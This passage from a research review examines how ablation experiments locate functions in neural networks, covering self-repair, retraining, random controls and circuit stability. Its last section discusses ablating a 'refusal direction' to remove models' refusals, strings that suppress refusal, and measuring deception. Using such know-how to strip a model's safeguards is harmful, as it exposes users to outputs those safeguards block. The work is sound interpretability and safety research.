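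In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divided self-repair into additive parts. When they set ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL to zero, the logit difference fell by 0.97 less than the heads' direct contribution would imply. Of this repair, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppressed it less. Another 0.51 was the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

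The 0.32 is the kind of released opposition that Ahmad and colleagues describe. The 0.51 might include more of it, because Gupta and colleagues grouped components by type and did not test whether each one responded in proportion to the damage. Fixed, gradual responses therefore probably explain much of what looks like self-repair. But normalization is a separate cause, and nobody has shown that every backup responds gradually.

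The amount of repair may also depend on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, ablating enough name-retrieving heads in each to lower the logit difference by 0.5 through direct effects alone. In the 410-million-parameter model, indirect effects added back about 0.55, so the model ended up favoring the right name slightly more than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the logit difference still fell by about 0.38. One reason is that suppression normally subtracted about 1.1 from the logit difference in the smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, so the larger model had less suppression that could be lifted.

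A method that misses these heads in a small model might therefore detect them in a large one. The OPT model family showed the same trend. But size can't be the only factor, because McGrath's model had 7 billion parameters and still restored about 70% of the lost logit at its middle layers. That experiment removed whole attention layers while the model recalled facts, so the task and the amount removed may matter too.

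## What would a permanent lesion be in an artificial network?

Self-repair leaves the weights unchanged, so permanently deleting a head from GPT-2 small would do the same damage however many prompts the model had processed. Unlike a brain, which adjusts by itself after a chronic lesion, a trained network adjusts only if someone changes it, so every ablation during a run is acute in the neuroscientists' sense.

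This suggests how experiments on brains might correspond to interventions on networks:

| Experiment on a brain | Closest intervention on a network | What can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden silencing | Ablation with a value that later layers were never fitted to, such as zero | Nothing |
| Lesion, tested after spontaneous recovery | Ablation, then recalibration without practice on the task | Steady levels, such as constants and biases |
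| Lesion, tested after rehabilitation | Ablation, then retraining on the task | Any remaining weights |

These matches are arguments by analogy. *Bridging Brains and Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explicitly compares retraining with rehabilitation. The other two are inferences from the experiments on animals and language models.

### The smallest recalibration

In Otchy's simulation of the songbird's HVC, the song recovered because each neuron shifted its firing threshold. Many artificial neurons have a similar threshold, set by a fixed number b called the bias. Their output is max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input and w the weights. If losing a component lowers w·x by 5 on every prompt, raising b by 5 restores the neuron's output exactly, even though the neuron receives no new information.

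Optimal ablation makes the same kind of repair, since replacing a component's output with a fitted constant acts like a shift in later biases. It is the smallest recalibration one can fit, because the constant is the same for every input. If zero-ablating a component badly damages a behavior, but replacing its output with a fitted constant avoids all of that damage, the component is permissive for the behavior in the neuroscientists' sense.

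The same component can be instructive for another behavior. Suppose a head normally writes 5, but writes 6 after a repeated name. If we fix its output at 5, whatever depends on the steady level survives, but later layers can no longer use this head to detect the repetition.

Two things complicate this reading. First, researchers fit the constant using the model's performance on the task, whereas Otchy's birds recovered before they sang again. Mean ablation is closer to homeostasis, because it restores the usual average without feedback about performance. Second, the constant might bring a backup into use, and calling the ablated component "permissive" would then be as misleading as it is for a brain region with a substitute.

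### Refitting biases and normalization

A larger recalibration adjusts biases throughout the network. In *PERP*, Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023) tried this on language models damaged by pruning, which removes weights to reduce the computing resources a model needs. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model OPT-2.7B, they zeroed the half of the weights with the smallest magnitudes, then retrained different sets of parameters for 1,000 steps on general web text. One set belonged to layer normalization, which rescales and shifts the numbers passing between layers.

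The table gives the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, so lower is better. It also gives average accuracy on tests, such as yes-or-no questions, that the researchers did not train the model on.

| What they retrained | Share of parameters | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 0% | 12.5 | 47.8% |
| Nothing (pruned model) | 0% | 265.1 | 40.0% |
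| Normalization | 0.013% | 17.2 | 44.7% |
| Biases | 0.034% | 16.6 | 45.3% |
| Everything | 100% | 15.6 | 45.4% |

Retraining the biases alone recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy, almost as much as retraining everything. Extra training on the same text did not improve the intact model, so the gain was a response to the damage. When the researchers removed 70% of the weights, the gap between retraining only a few parameters and retraining all of them widened. Perplexity rose to 7,252. Retraining the biases alone reduced it to 37.2, and retraining all parameters reduced it to 26.9.

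These results suggest, but don't prove, that much of the immediate damage came from shifted levels rather than lost information. In this model, 0.034% of the parameters is still about 900,000 numbers, far more than a constant for one head. Zimmer and colleagues cite a finding that a network with otherwise random weights can reach significant accuracy when only its normalization parameters are trained. Refitting these parameters can therefore create abilities as well as restore them. Training on general text also gives a language model practice at predicting the next token, even if the text doesn't contain the test questions.

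In another experiment, they repaired each block of layers separately, adjusting its remaining weights until its output on 128 text samples resembled that of the original weights. This procedure does not use the model's final answer, just as homeostasis does not depend on how the song sounds. In a version of OPT with 30 billion parameters, it raised accuracy from 36.4% to 51.8%, compared with 55.1% for the intact model. But the procedure relied on a record of the intact system's output, which a brain does not have.

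### Retraining on the task

Researchers had retrained damaged networks on their original tasks well before these experiments. In 2019, Meyes and colleagues zeroed 25% of the filters (units that each detect one pattern) in a layer of VGG-19, an image-recognition network. The layer was one of the two where ablation did the most harm. They then froze the earlier layers and retrained the rest. After one pass through the training images, the network came within 1 percentage point of its original top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the right label was among its five highest-ranked answers. They repeated the damage and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and the network still came within 4 points of its original accuracy.

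The initial drop in accuracy poorly predicted how well the network would recover. Accuracy right after the ablation varied by up to 30 points depending on which filters the researchers removed, but the network recovered equally well.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied where in a network a lost function reappears. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to find names of people, places and organizations in text, then removed the half of its neurons that responded most specifically to place names. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its finds that are correct, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes of retraining brought it back to 0.915.

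After retraining, the last layer's share of the neurons most sensitive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while the share in a layer two steps earlier rose from 14% to 20%. Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to similar words before. A researcher who examined only the retrained model would be misled about where the original processed place names.

The results for another small model, DistilGPT2, are a reason for caution. Removing the place-name neurons lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The place-name neurons were evidently not the ones the task depended on most. After eight passes of retraining, the model without them scored 0.507, well above the intact model, so the retraining had also taught it something new.

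Wang, Sun and colleagues compared general retraining with retraining on the task itself in a damaged network. They used OLMoE, which has 64 small networks called experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token. The researchers damaged experts that mattered for grammar or for meaning by replacing their weights with random numbers. They then froze the damaged experts and retrained the others, either on everyday dialogue or on examples from the same dataset as the test.

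| Test | Intact | Damaged | Retrained on dialogue | Retrained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 98.9% |
| Judging whether sentences are similar (correlation with human ratings) | 0.569 | 0.089 | 0.210 | 0.619 |

Dialogue recovered 44% of the loss in grammar and 25% of the loss in meaning. Training on the task raised both scores above those of the intact model, which had no such training. The higher scores show that the remaining experts can learn the task, but they don't show how much of the original ability survived the damage.

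### Could the model do without the part, or did it never use it?

Researchers also test importance by removing something and then retraining. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed this for input pixels instead of internal components. The researchers replaced pixels with an average color and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels without retraining, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.5%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it because the images were so unfamiliar.

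*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts this test among the more defensible ones because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. But the retrained network is not the one that the researchers set out to explain, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. An artificial dataset in their paper shows why this matters. Each example has 16 inputs:

xᵢ = aᵢz/10 + dᵢη + εᵢ/10

The model's task is to classify whether z is positive. Only four of the 16 inputs contain z, because aᵢ is zero for the other twelve. All of them contain the same noise η in different proportions dᵢ, and each also has a little noise εᵢ of its own.

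When the researchers removed the twelve inputs without z first, accuracy fell quickly unless they retrained the model. With retraining, it held up until they began to remove the other four. Hooker and colleagues treat the early drop as an error, since the twelve inputs contain nothing about z. But by the formula, the original model can use them to estimate η and subtract it from the four inputs that contain z. A retrained model can cancel the noise using those four inputs alone. Both results are therefore correct, since the original model used the twelve inputs but a model can be retrained to do without them.

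If retraining restores a behavior after a researcher removes a component such as an attention head, the remaining weights could learn that behavior, but the intact model may still have relied on the removed component every time it produced the behavior.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, show how little recovery can reveal about the original model. They trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens and removed about half of it, either by dropping whole layers or by making every layer narrower. They then retrained the result on another 50 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained networks of the same reduced shapes from random weights. The table shows perplexity:

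| Stage | Fewer layers | Narrower layers |
|---|---|---|
| Right after pruning | 364 | 36,761 |
| Pruned, then retrained on 50 billion tokens | 9.41 | 9.01 |
| Random weights, trained on 50 billion tokens | 10.77 | 11.17 |
| Random weights, trained on 250 billion tokens | 9.01 | 8.69 |

The narrower model started out about a hundred times worse but ended up slightly better, so the immediate damage was again a poor predictor of recovery. With enough data, networks trained from scratch did better than the pruned ones. Full recovery after long retraining therefore isn't evidence that the original model already had another way to do the task.

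The speed of recovery is more informative. When trained on the same 50 billion tokens, the pruned models did clearly better than models started from random weights, so useful structure had survived the pruning. A researcher who retrains a model after an ablation could make the same comparison with a randomly initialized network. But even a fast recovery would not show whether the intact model had used the removed part.

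### Where the comparison fails

An artificial network has no homeostasis, so researchers decide which parameters may change after a lesion, on what data and toward what goal. How much the network recovers depends on these choices as well as on the damage, and no particular choice corresponds to what a brain does in two days.

A network also does not change between training steps, so researchers can't wait for it to recover on its own, as HVC could overnight. But they can control practice much more strictly than they can in an animal, by leaving the task out of the retraining data.

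A lesion in an artificial network is also far more exact than one in a brain, because no drug spreads to neighboring components and no nerve fibers pass through the damaged area. A researcher can restore the original weights and test every treatment on the same model. Otchy's team came close to doing this in only one rat.

This precision can make an ablation less like a natural injury. *Built to Last* (2018), which simulates a moth's sense of smell, compared switching neurons off with a more realistic kind of damage. The effects of the two were predictably related in a population of 30,000 largely interchangeable neurons, but not in a small group of specialized ones. Wang, Sun and colleagues chose random weights over zeros for a similar reason, arguing that damaged brain regions often remain active. But random weights make an expert send arbitrary output, so the immediate damage probably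 includes what Li and Janson call spoofing.

Neurons also regularly stop firing for a moment, so their targets sometimes receive nothing from them, whereas an attention head may never output zero on any real input. Even sudden silencing is therefore only loosely comparable to zero ablation, and the size of the disturbance in one system can't be used to predict its size in the other.

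## Which controls separate a located function from general damage?

Removing enough of a network makes it worse at almost everything, whichever parts a researcher removes. A drop in performance on one task is therefore evidence that a component serves that task only if removing comparable components causes a smaller drop, and if performance on other tasks falls less. Researchers need to check both, whatever replacement value they use.

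### Comparison with random components

The usual control is to ablate a random set of components that resembles the chosen set. The random set should have the same number of components, because removing more usually does more damage. It should also have the same types, because losing a whole MLP block isn't comparable to losing one of many attention heads, and come from the same layers, because some layers are much more fragile than others.

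Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, turn this comparison into a score:

necessity = (accuracy with random set ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / intact accuracy

Suppose a model answers 90% of prompts correctly when intact, 30% with the circuit ablated, and 45% with a matched random set ablated. Without the control, the circuit seems to account for 60 of the 90 points, or two-thirds of the model's accuracy. But ablating the random set lowers accuracy by 45 points, so the circuit's necessity beyond general damage is only (45 − 30)/90 = 0.17.

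Matching the layer is especially important at the start of a model. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, mean-ablated attention heads in three models that use about 1 billion parameters per token. One task was to continue a sequence, such as the days of the week. In OLMo 1B, the five heads whose attention pattern best fitted this task were all in the first layer. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, to zero. But ablating five other heads from the first layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, so most of the damage had little to do with which heads Xu chose.

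That average comes from ten random draws with a standard deviation of 18.1 points. Xu's first single draw lowered accuracy by only 40.7 points, which made the chosen heads look twice as harmful as random ones. In Pythia 1B, the effect of ablating random sets on the same task ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1. The contrast can be much clearer in later layers. Ablating five Pythia heads linked to comparing years, spread over five layers, lowered performance on that task by 69 points, while ablating random heads from those layers made almost no difference.

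Accuracy can also hide differences between the chosen set and the control. OLMo's accuracy was already zero without the chosen heads, so it could not show further damage. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, avoided this by measuring the log-probability GPT-2 small gave the correct word. The prompts listed four words, then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth.

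Huang ablated every head separately on 100 prompts and picked the five with the largest effects. Huang then tested those five on 100 new prompts, because some heads at the top of any ranking are there by luck. Zeroing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which cuts a typical probability by about a third. The average for other heads from the same layers was 0.05, and none of 1,000 random sets of five reached 0.41. Four of the chosen heads were in the first two layers, so early heads can pass this control.

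The code Huang started from had an error that would have made all these comparisons meaningless. It zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the model had mixed the heads together, so it removed a little of every head instead of all of one. The faulty and corrected versions shared none of their top five heads, and their scores were almost uncorrelated (0.06). Huang therefore added automatic tests to check that each ablation changes only the intended head's output.

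Ablating even a well-matched random set usually damages the model less than ablating the chosen set. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroing one type of attention weight in the first 13 layers of a small Gemma model cut its responses to about a tenth of their normal length. Zeroing the same number of random weights left the length unchanged. The comparison shows that the effect depends on which weights are zeroed, but a model that barely produces text may show many symptoms unrelated to what those weights do.

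A lesion may make a model's internal activity worse at predicting brain recordings because it damages the model generally, not because it removes a function located in the lesioned parameters. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and proposes a stricter control, which removes different parameters but lowers general language performance by the same amount. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used a similar control in its search for backup heads.

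### Harm to other tasks

To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, Li and Subramani ablate circuits found for other tasks and measure the effect on the same task:

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating other tasks' circuits

In the example above, ablating the task's own circuit lowers the score by 90 − 30 = 60 points. If ablating other tasks' circuits lowers that same score by 55 points on average, the gap is only 5 points, so the circuit is hardly specific to the task. Because every drop is measured on the same task, the gap doesn't depend on whether that task is easier to disrupt than others.

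Li and Subramani tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a question about colors, and two sets of science exam questions. They estimated each unit's importance with EAP-IG and RelP, which both approximate the effect of swapping outputs between a normal and a corrupted prompt. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimates. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of its prompts.

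They ran the main tests with zero ablation and repeated them with mean ablation. "Reuse" is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, for the median combination of model and task. The other columns are averages, and the gaps are in percentage points:

| Units and method | Reuse | Necessity (zero) | Gap (zero) | Gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
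| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts but not specific to a task, while neuron circuits are specific but not consistent. Mean ablation leads to the same conclusions, so they don't depend on zero ablation. The 5.4-point average gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13 to 14 points. The gaps in the other three models were between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

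The large circuits are unspecific mainly because they overlap across tasks. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average, whereas the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks perform general computation that every task requires.

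The size of the circuits makes some of this overlap unavoidable. The EAP-IG circuit for addition in Gemma 2 2B contains about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Any two circuits that large must share at least 22 blocks, so ablating either one will do similar damage. The random control also fails because only two MLP blocks remain outside the circuit, too few to match its 24. Removing fewer blocks in the control will probably make the necessity score too high. RelP's circuits overlap less, but ablating them did little more harm than ablating random sets, so little of the damage could have been specific.

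Some components did pass the test. When the researchers ablated only the components in addition's circuit that were not also in another task's, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. No other task gave a similar result.

A circuit can also recur across prompts because the prompts share a template, even if it doesn't select the answer. Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B to find features that recurred across prompts for indirect object identification. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own most important features sharply lowered the probability of the right name. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

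Huang's five heads easily passed the random control but did not clearly pass a test of specificity. Zeroing them lowered the log-probability by 0.14 more on the copying task than on simple addition, but about 8% of random sets showed a difference at least that large. In a larger run with 500 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.06 and about 27% of random sets matched it. The heads chosen in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, did pass the specificity test. Addition was a weak comparison for GPT-2 small because the model never got a sum right.

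### Double dissociation

If ablating part A harms addition more than finding the right name, A may be important for addition, or addition may be the more fragile task. Neuropsychologists face the same ambiguity with patients, so they look for a second lesion with the opposite pattern. The two results together are called a double dissociation. The standard example in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* is that damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it.

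Here is what a double dissociation might look like in a language model, with invented drops in accuracy:

| Ablated part | Addition | Finding the name |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 points | 10 points |
| B | 5 points | 35 points |

General damage alone can't explain these results if more damage always makes both tasks worse. The addition scores would then mean that A did more damage than B, while the name scores would mean that B did more than A. In Li and Subramani's terms, both tasks have a positive specificity gap, 35 points for addition (40 − 5) and 25 for finding the name (35 − 10).

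A double dissociation still doesn't prove that each task has a separate module. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial literature in which distributed networks produce double dissociations without separable parts. For example, psychologists often explain a double dissociation between verbal and spatial memory by assuming a separate store for each. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduced the dissociation in a model without separate stores by varying which features of the material the model encoded.

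A specific deficit also doesn't show what the missing part computes. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an experiment that disabled a processor's transistors one at a time and checked which video games would still start. Individually disabling 1,565 of them had no effect and disabling 1,560 others stopped every game, but some transistors stopped only one game. The paper says it would be grossly misleading to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that a particular game happens to need.

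### Would other prompts give the same result?

Li and Subramani measured accuracy on 200 prompts that they had not used to find the circuits. At an accuracy of 30%, the standard error for 200 prompts is √(0.3 × 0.7/200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. A 5-point gap for one task in one model could therefore easily be due to chance. Their published averages are more precise because they cover 30 combinations of model and task.

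The importance of a component also varies between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half of the average effect. When they estimated the effects with a fast approximation from the same family as EAP-IG, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

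Méloux and colleagues repeated the search for circuits on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawn from the original prompts with repeats. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two circuits found this way shared only 56% of their combined connections. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if this overlap exceeds 80% over at least 100 resamples. Changing the search settings had even larger effects, sometimes producing circuits that overlapped with a typical circuit by less than 10%. But those circuits had only about ten connections, so a few borderline choices about which connections to include could change most of the circuit.

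Some of this instability comes from the search method, not the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) changed how EAP-IG scores connections, and the resulting circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as before. But the circuits still depended on wording. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections.

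Méloux and colleagues found a more reassuring overlap of 80% after rephrasing prompts, but they did not rephrase the prompts for verbs. They also compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared circuits for individual prompts. Averaging can combine several mechanisms into one circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing two tasks in one dataset, addition and recalling which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A researcher who saw only these two high scores might conclude that the tasks share a mechanism.

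The same can happen within what people consider one task. Rai and colleagues made 136 comparisons between variants of a task, such as sentences with two or three names. The circuit for each variant also worked on the other in only 43 of them. On the box task, one circuit's faithfulness fell from 0.93 on questions about the first object in the prompt to 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

An extreme faithfulness score on a single prompt is less worrying than it looks, because faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's and can become very large when the full model's effect is tiny. If the full model's preference for the right answer changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the faithfulness is 21, although the two differ by only 0.2. Wu, Tonin and Cevher attribute most extreme scores to division by a tiny effect.

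Comparisons between circuits can also be unreliable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and checked whether the more faithful one also reproduced the model's behavior better on new prompts. On the task with years, the more faithful circuit did worse in 4.4% of comparisons under resampling, but in 53.4% under zero ablation, which is no better than chance. There is less evidence about whether interventions based on a circuit work consistently when researchers repeat the circuit search. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a score for this but leaves measuring it at scale to future work.

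### Errors that pass every control

Nif, the songbird region that is only permissive for adult song, might pass all of these controls. Otchy and colleagues' injections into neighboring tissue left the song intact, and silencing Nif had a reliable effect across birds. If the birds' other behavior was unaffected, Nif would also look specific to song. The controls can show that losing a particular part matters for a particular behavior, but not whether that part is permissive or instructive.

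Random controls also don't match how strongly the replacement disturbs the network. Setting a head to zero is a larger change if the head normally has a large output. Zeroing such a head could do more damage than zeroing random heads from the same layer, even if its output carries no information about the task. Testing for unnatural activity in later layers or changing the head's output in steps may reveal this.

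These controls are designed to catch components that look more important than they are. They can't find a component that self-repair hides, so an important head such as a name mover in GPT-2 small could fail the comparison with random heads.

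## How far can ablation locate refusal, deception and awareness of being tested?

In indirect object identification, a single word shows whether GPT-2 small has found the right name. Refusing a harmful request, deceiving a user and noticing a test are harder to locate by ablation, because each can take many forms and may only become clear over pages of text. Mistakes are also more serious, because a developer who wrongly believes that one component produces deception might monitor that component and miss deception that arises elsewhere.

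### Why these behaviors are harder to study

Matched prompts for counterfactual ablation are hard to build. Researchers can easily replace one name with another, but turning a harmful request into a harmless one usually changes the topic and vocabulary too. If a component's output differs between the two requests, the difference may come from the harmfulness, the topic or the vocabulary.

Mean ablation can mislead when a behavior is rare. Suppose a component outputs 10 when a model is deceiving someone and 0 otherwise, and the model deceives on 1 prompt in 1,000. The component's average output is 0.01, so under mean ablation later layers receive almost exactly what they would in an honest run. Zero ablation has the same effect, and so does resampling 999 times out of 1,000. The three methods would agree closely, but only because they all insert the value for honesty. On the dose scale that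 Ahmad and colleagues use, this reverses the signal (a dose of about −1) instead of removing it (a dose of 0). To remove it, a researcher would have to average over equal numbers of deceptive and honest prompts, which gives 5.

Researchers also have to decide whether each response counts as a refusal or a lie. They often search for stock phrases or have another language model grade the text, and both methods make errors. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes the AI company Anthropic's safety report on one of its models partly because the graders came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

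Finally, a badly damaged model may stop refusing simply because it can no longer write sentences. Here is an invented case with 100 harmful requests:

| Response | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 40 |
| Coherent answer | 10 | 15 |
| Incoherent text | 0 | 45 |

Refusals fall by 50 points, but the number of coherent answers rises by only five. Most of the fall therefore comes from damage to the model, so it doesn't show that the ablated component was responsible for most refusals.

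Leaving out the incoherent responses only partly solves the problem. Of the 55 coherent responses, 40 (73%) are refusals, but that percentage is a fair estimate only if the ablation was equally likely to garble would-be refusals and would-be answers. Without the garbling, the refusal rate could have been anywhere from 40%, if none of the 45 garbled responses would have been refusals, to 85%, if all of them would have been.

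Making a model produce a particular new behavior is stronger evidence than making it lose one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tried to replace one answer with another by changing selected features in a language model. Random features, matched in number and layer, suppressed the original answer 74% to 88% of the time in most subject areas, roughly as often as the selected features did. But the selected features produced the intended new answer 5 to 20 times as often as the random ones. The suppression multiplied features by −2, which reversed their contributions instead of removing them. This may be why almost any set of features was enough to suppress the original answer.

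### Refusal as a direction

In the best-known case study of this kind, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a direction in the residual stream that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Setting the activations' component along this direction to zero greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and increasing it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

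The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would count gibberish as a successful answer. So they also had another model judge whether each response was unsafe, and gave the ablated models standard tests of knowledge, science and math. In the largest model of each family, these scores changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics that chat models refuse to discuss.

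General damage therefore probably doesn't explain most of the lost refusals. The main experiments don't compare against a random direction, but the refusals of harmless requests partly make up for this, because damage alone would be unlikely to produce them.

The direction seems to be instructive, since its value differs between harmful and harmless requests and changing it either way changes the response accordingly. However, it carries the result of earlier computation, so the experiment doesn't show where in the model that result arises. The direction's meaning is also unclear, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The response about yoga fits that reading, although a model pushed to refuse might also invent a reason afterwards.

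### Where is the neutral point?

Arditi and colleagues used zero as the replacement value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* objects that a network's typical level of a behavior is usually not zero, and proposes measuring from the average on harmless requests instead.

Suppose, for illustration, that activations along the direction average 20 on harmless requests and 30 on harmful ones. Changing a harmful request's value from 30 to 20 brings it to the usual level for harmless requests. Changing it to 0 moves it three times as far, to a level that may never occur on real input.

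The recurrent network, which is not a transformer, produced nonsense when ablated with zeros but coherent text when ablated with the harmless average. A search for refusal phrases would have counted the nonsense as a success because it contained no apology.

This is a rare direct comparison of replacement values for a safety-relevant behavior, but the paper illustrates the contrast with only one prompt in one model. The harmless average isn't neutral either, because it gives later layers the usual signal for a harmless request. Like counterfactual ablation, the procedure deletes the original signal and inserts a false one. Neither study tried resampling, a fitted constant or an average over equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so their results can't separate the effect of losing the original signal from the effect of inserting the false one.

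A single direction may also be only part of the mechanism. With the harmless average as the reference point, responses still depended somewhat on the request. The paper suggests that the direction may be imperfect or the ablation may leave some information behind. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats a single direction as a special case and studies several together. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that, of the directions it tested, the one that best distinguished the two kinds of prompts was the least effective to ablate. Later layers don't necessarily use the information that a researcher can read from a model's state.

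The strength of an ablation also affects the result. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) studied refusals on politically sensitive topics. Weak ablation left most refusals in place, stronger ablation eliminated them, and the strongest made the text less coherent. Results from the strongest setting alone would have mixed the specific effect on refusal with damage to the model. The paper cautions that some of the prompts used to choose a strength were also test prompts, so the effect may be smaller on new ones.

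### Heads and neurons credited with safety

Arditi and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that supply the refusal signal. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, they picked the eight heads whose outputs had the largest component along the refusal direction on harmful requests. They then added a string known to stop the model from refusing. The heads' contributions dropped sharply, and their attention shifted from the request to the added string. A random string of the same length did not have this effect.

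The random string is a good control for the presence of extra text. But the researchers changed the prompt and did not ablate the heads, so the experiment can't show that refusal depends on them. If they were ablated, other heads might take over, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small. The result also comes from only one model and one string.

At least in reward models, a part's direct contribution to the score is a poor guide to the effect of intervening on that part. Nadaf ranked the parts of two such models by how much each contributed to the difference in score between a better and a worse response. Nadaf then swapped each part's output between the two responses and ranked the parts again by the resulting change. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Of about 695 pairs of responses per model, 200 concerned safety. Nadaf suspects that redundant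 pathways compensate for the swapped parts. If the same holds for refusal, the eight heads may not be the ones that matter most.

According to Arditi and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found that removing a set of neurons and parts of weight matrices weakened a model's safeguards while preserving its usefulness. Li and colleagues changed refusal by setting selected neurons to zero, but Arditi and colleagues describe the effects on overall performance as unclear, so general damage could explain the change. Wei and colleagues' result is better evidence of a specific role, but preserved usefulness doesn't show whether the neurons are instructive or permissive.

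Ablating heads or MLP blocks may also affect more than the targeted behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of these components had poor specificity, and warns that this matters for safety interventions, which often assume that a model's functions are separable. The study did not test refusal, so a set of "safety heads" might still be specific to it.

### What should a random direction match?

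Many studies of directions use a random direction as the control, but this can be too weak a comparison. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 false answers from the language model Minerva-7B. Ablating the direction for the false answer's token corrected 11 of them. Ablating the direction for an unrelated token, the direction for the true answer or a random direction corrected none. The graders did not know which treatment had produced each answer.

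However, ablating the random direction changed only 7 of the 25 outputs, compared with 22 for the false answer's direction. Geometry may explain the difference. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given state, so ablating it can look harmless simply because it removes almost nothing. For example, a state of length 64 in 4,096 dimensions typically extends only 64/√4,096 = 1 unit along a random direction, whereas it might extend 20 units along a direction the model uses.

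The other two directions are more informative controls because they correspond to real tokens. Together with the blind grading, they make general damage an unlikely explanation for the 11 corrections. But the ablated direction carries the wrong answer, so removing it may simply make that answer's token less likely and leave the true answer as the next best candidate. The experiment doesn't show that the model was deceiving anyone or locate the process that favored the false answer.

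*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a direction that affects whether models decline to answer with random directions, adding vectors of equal length so that the interventions matched in size. The random directions had no clear systematic effect, but this control relied on a single run.

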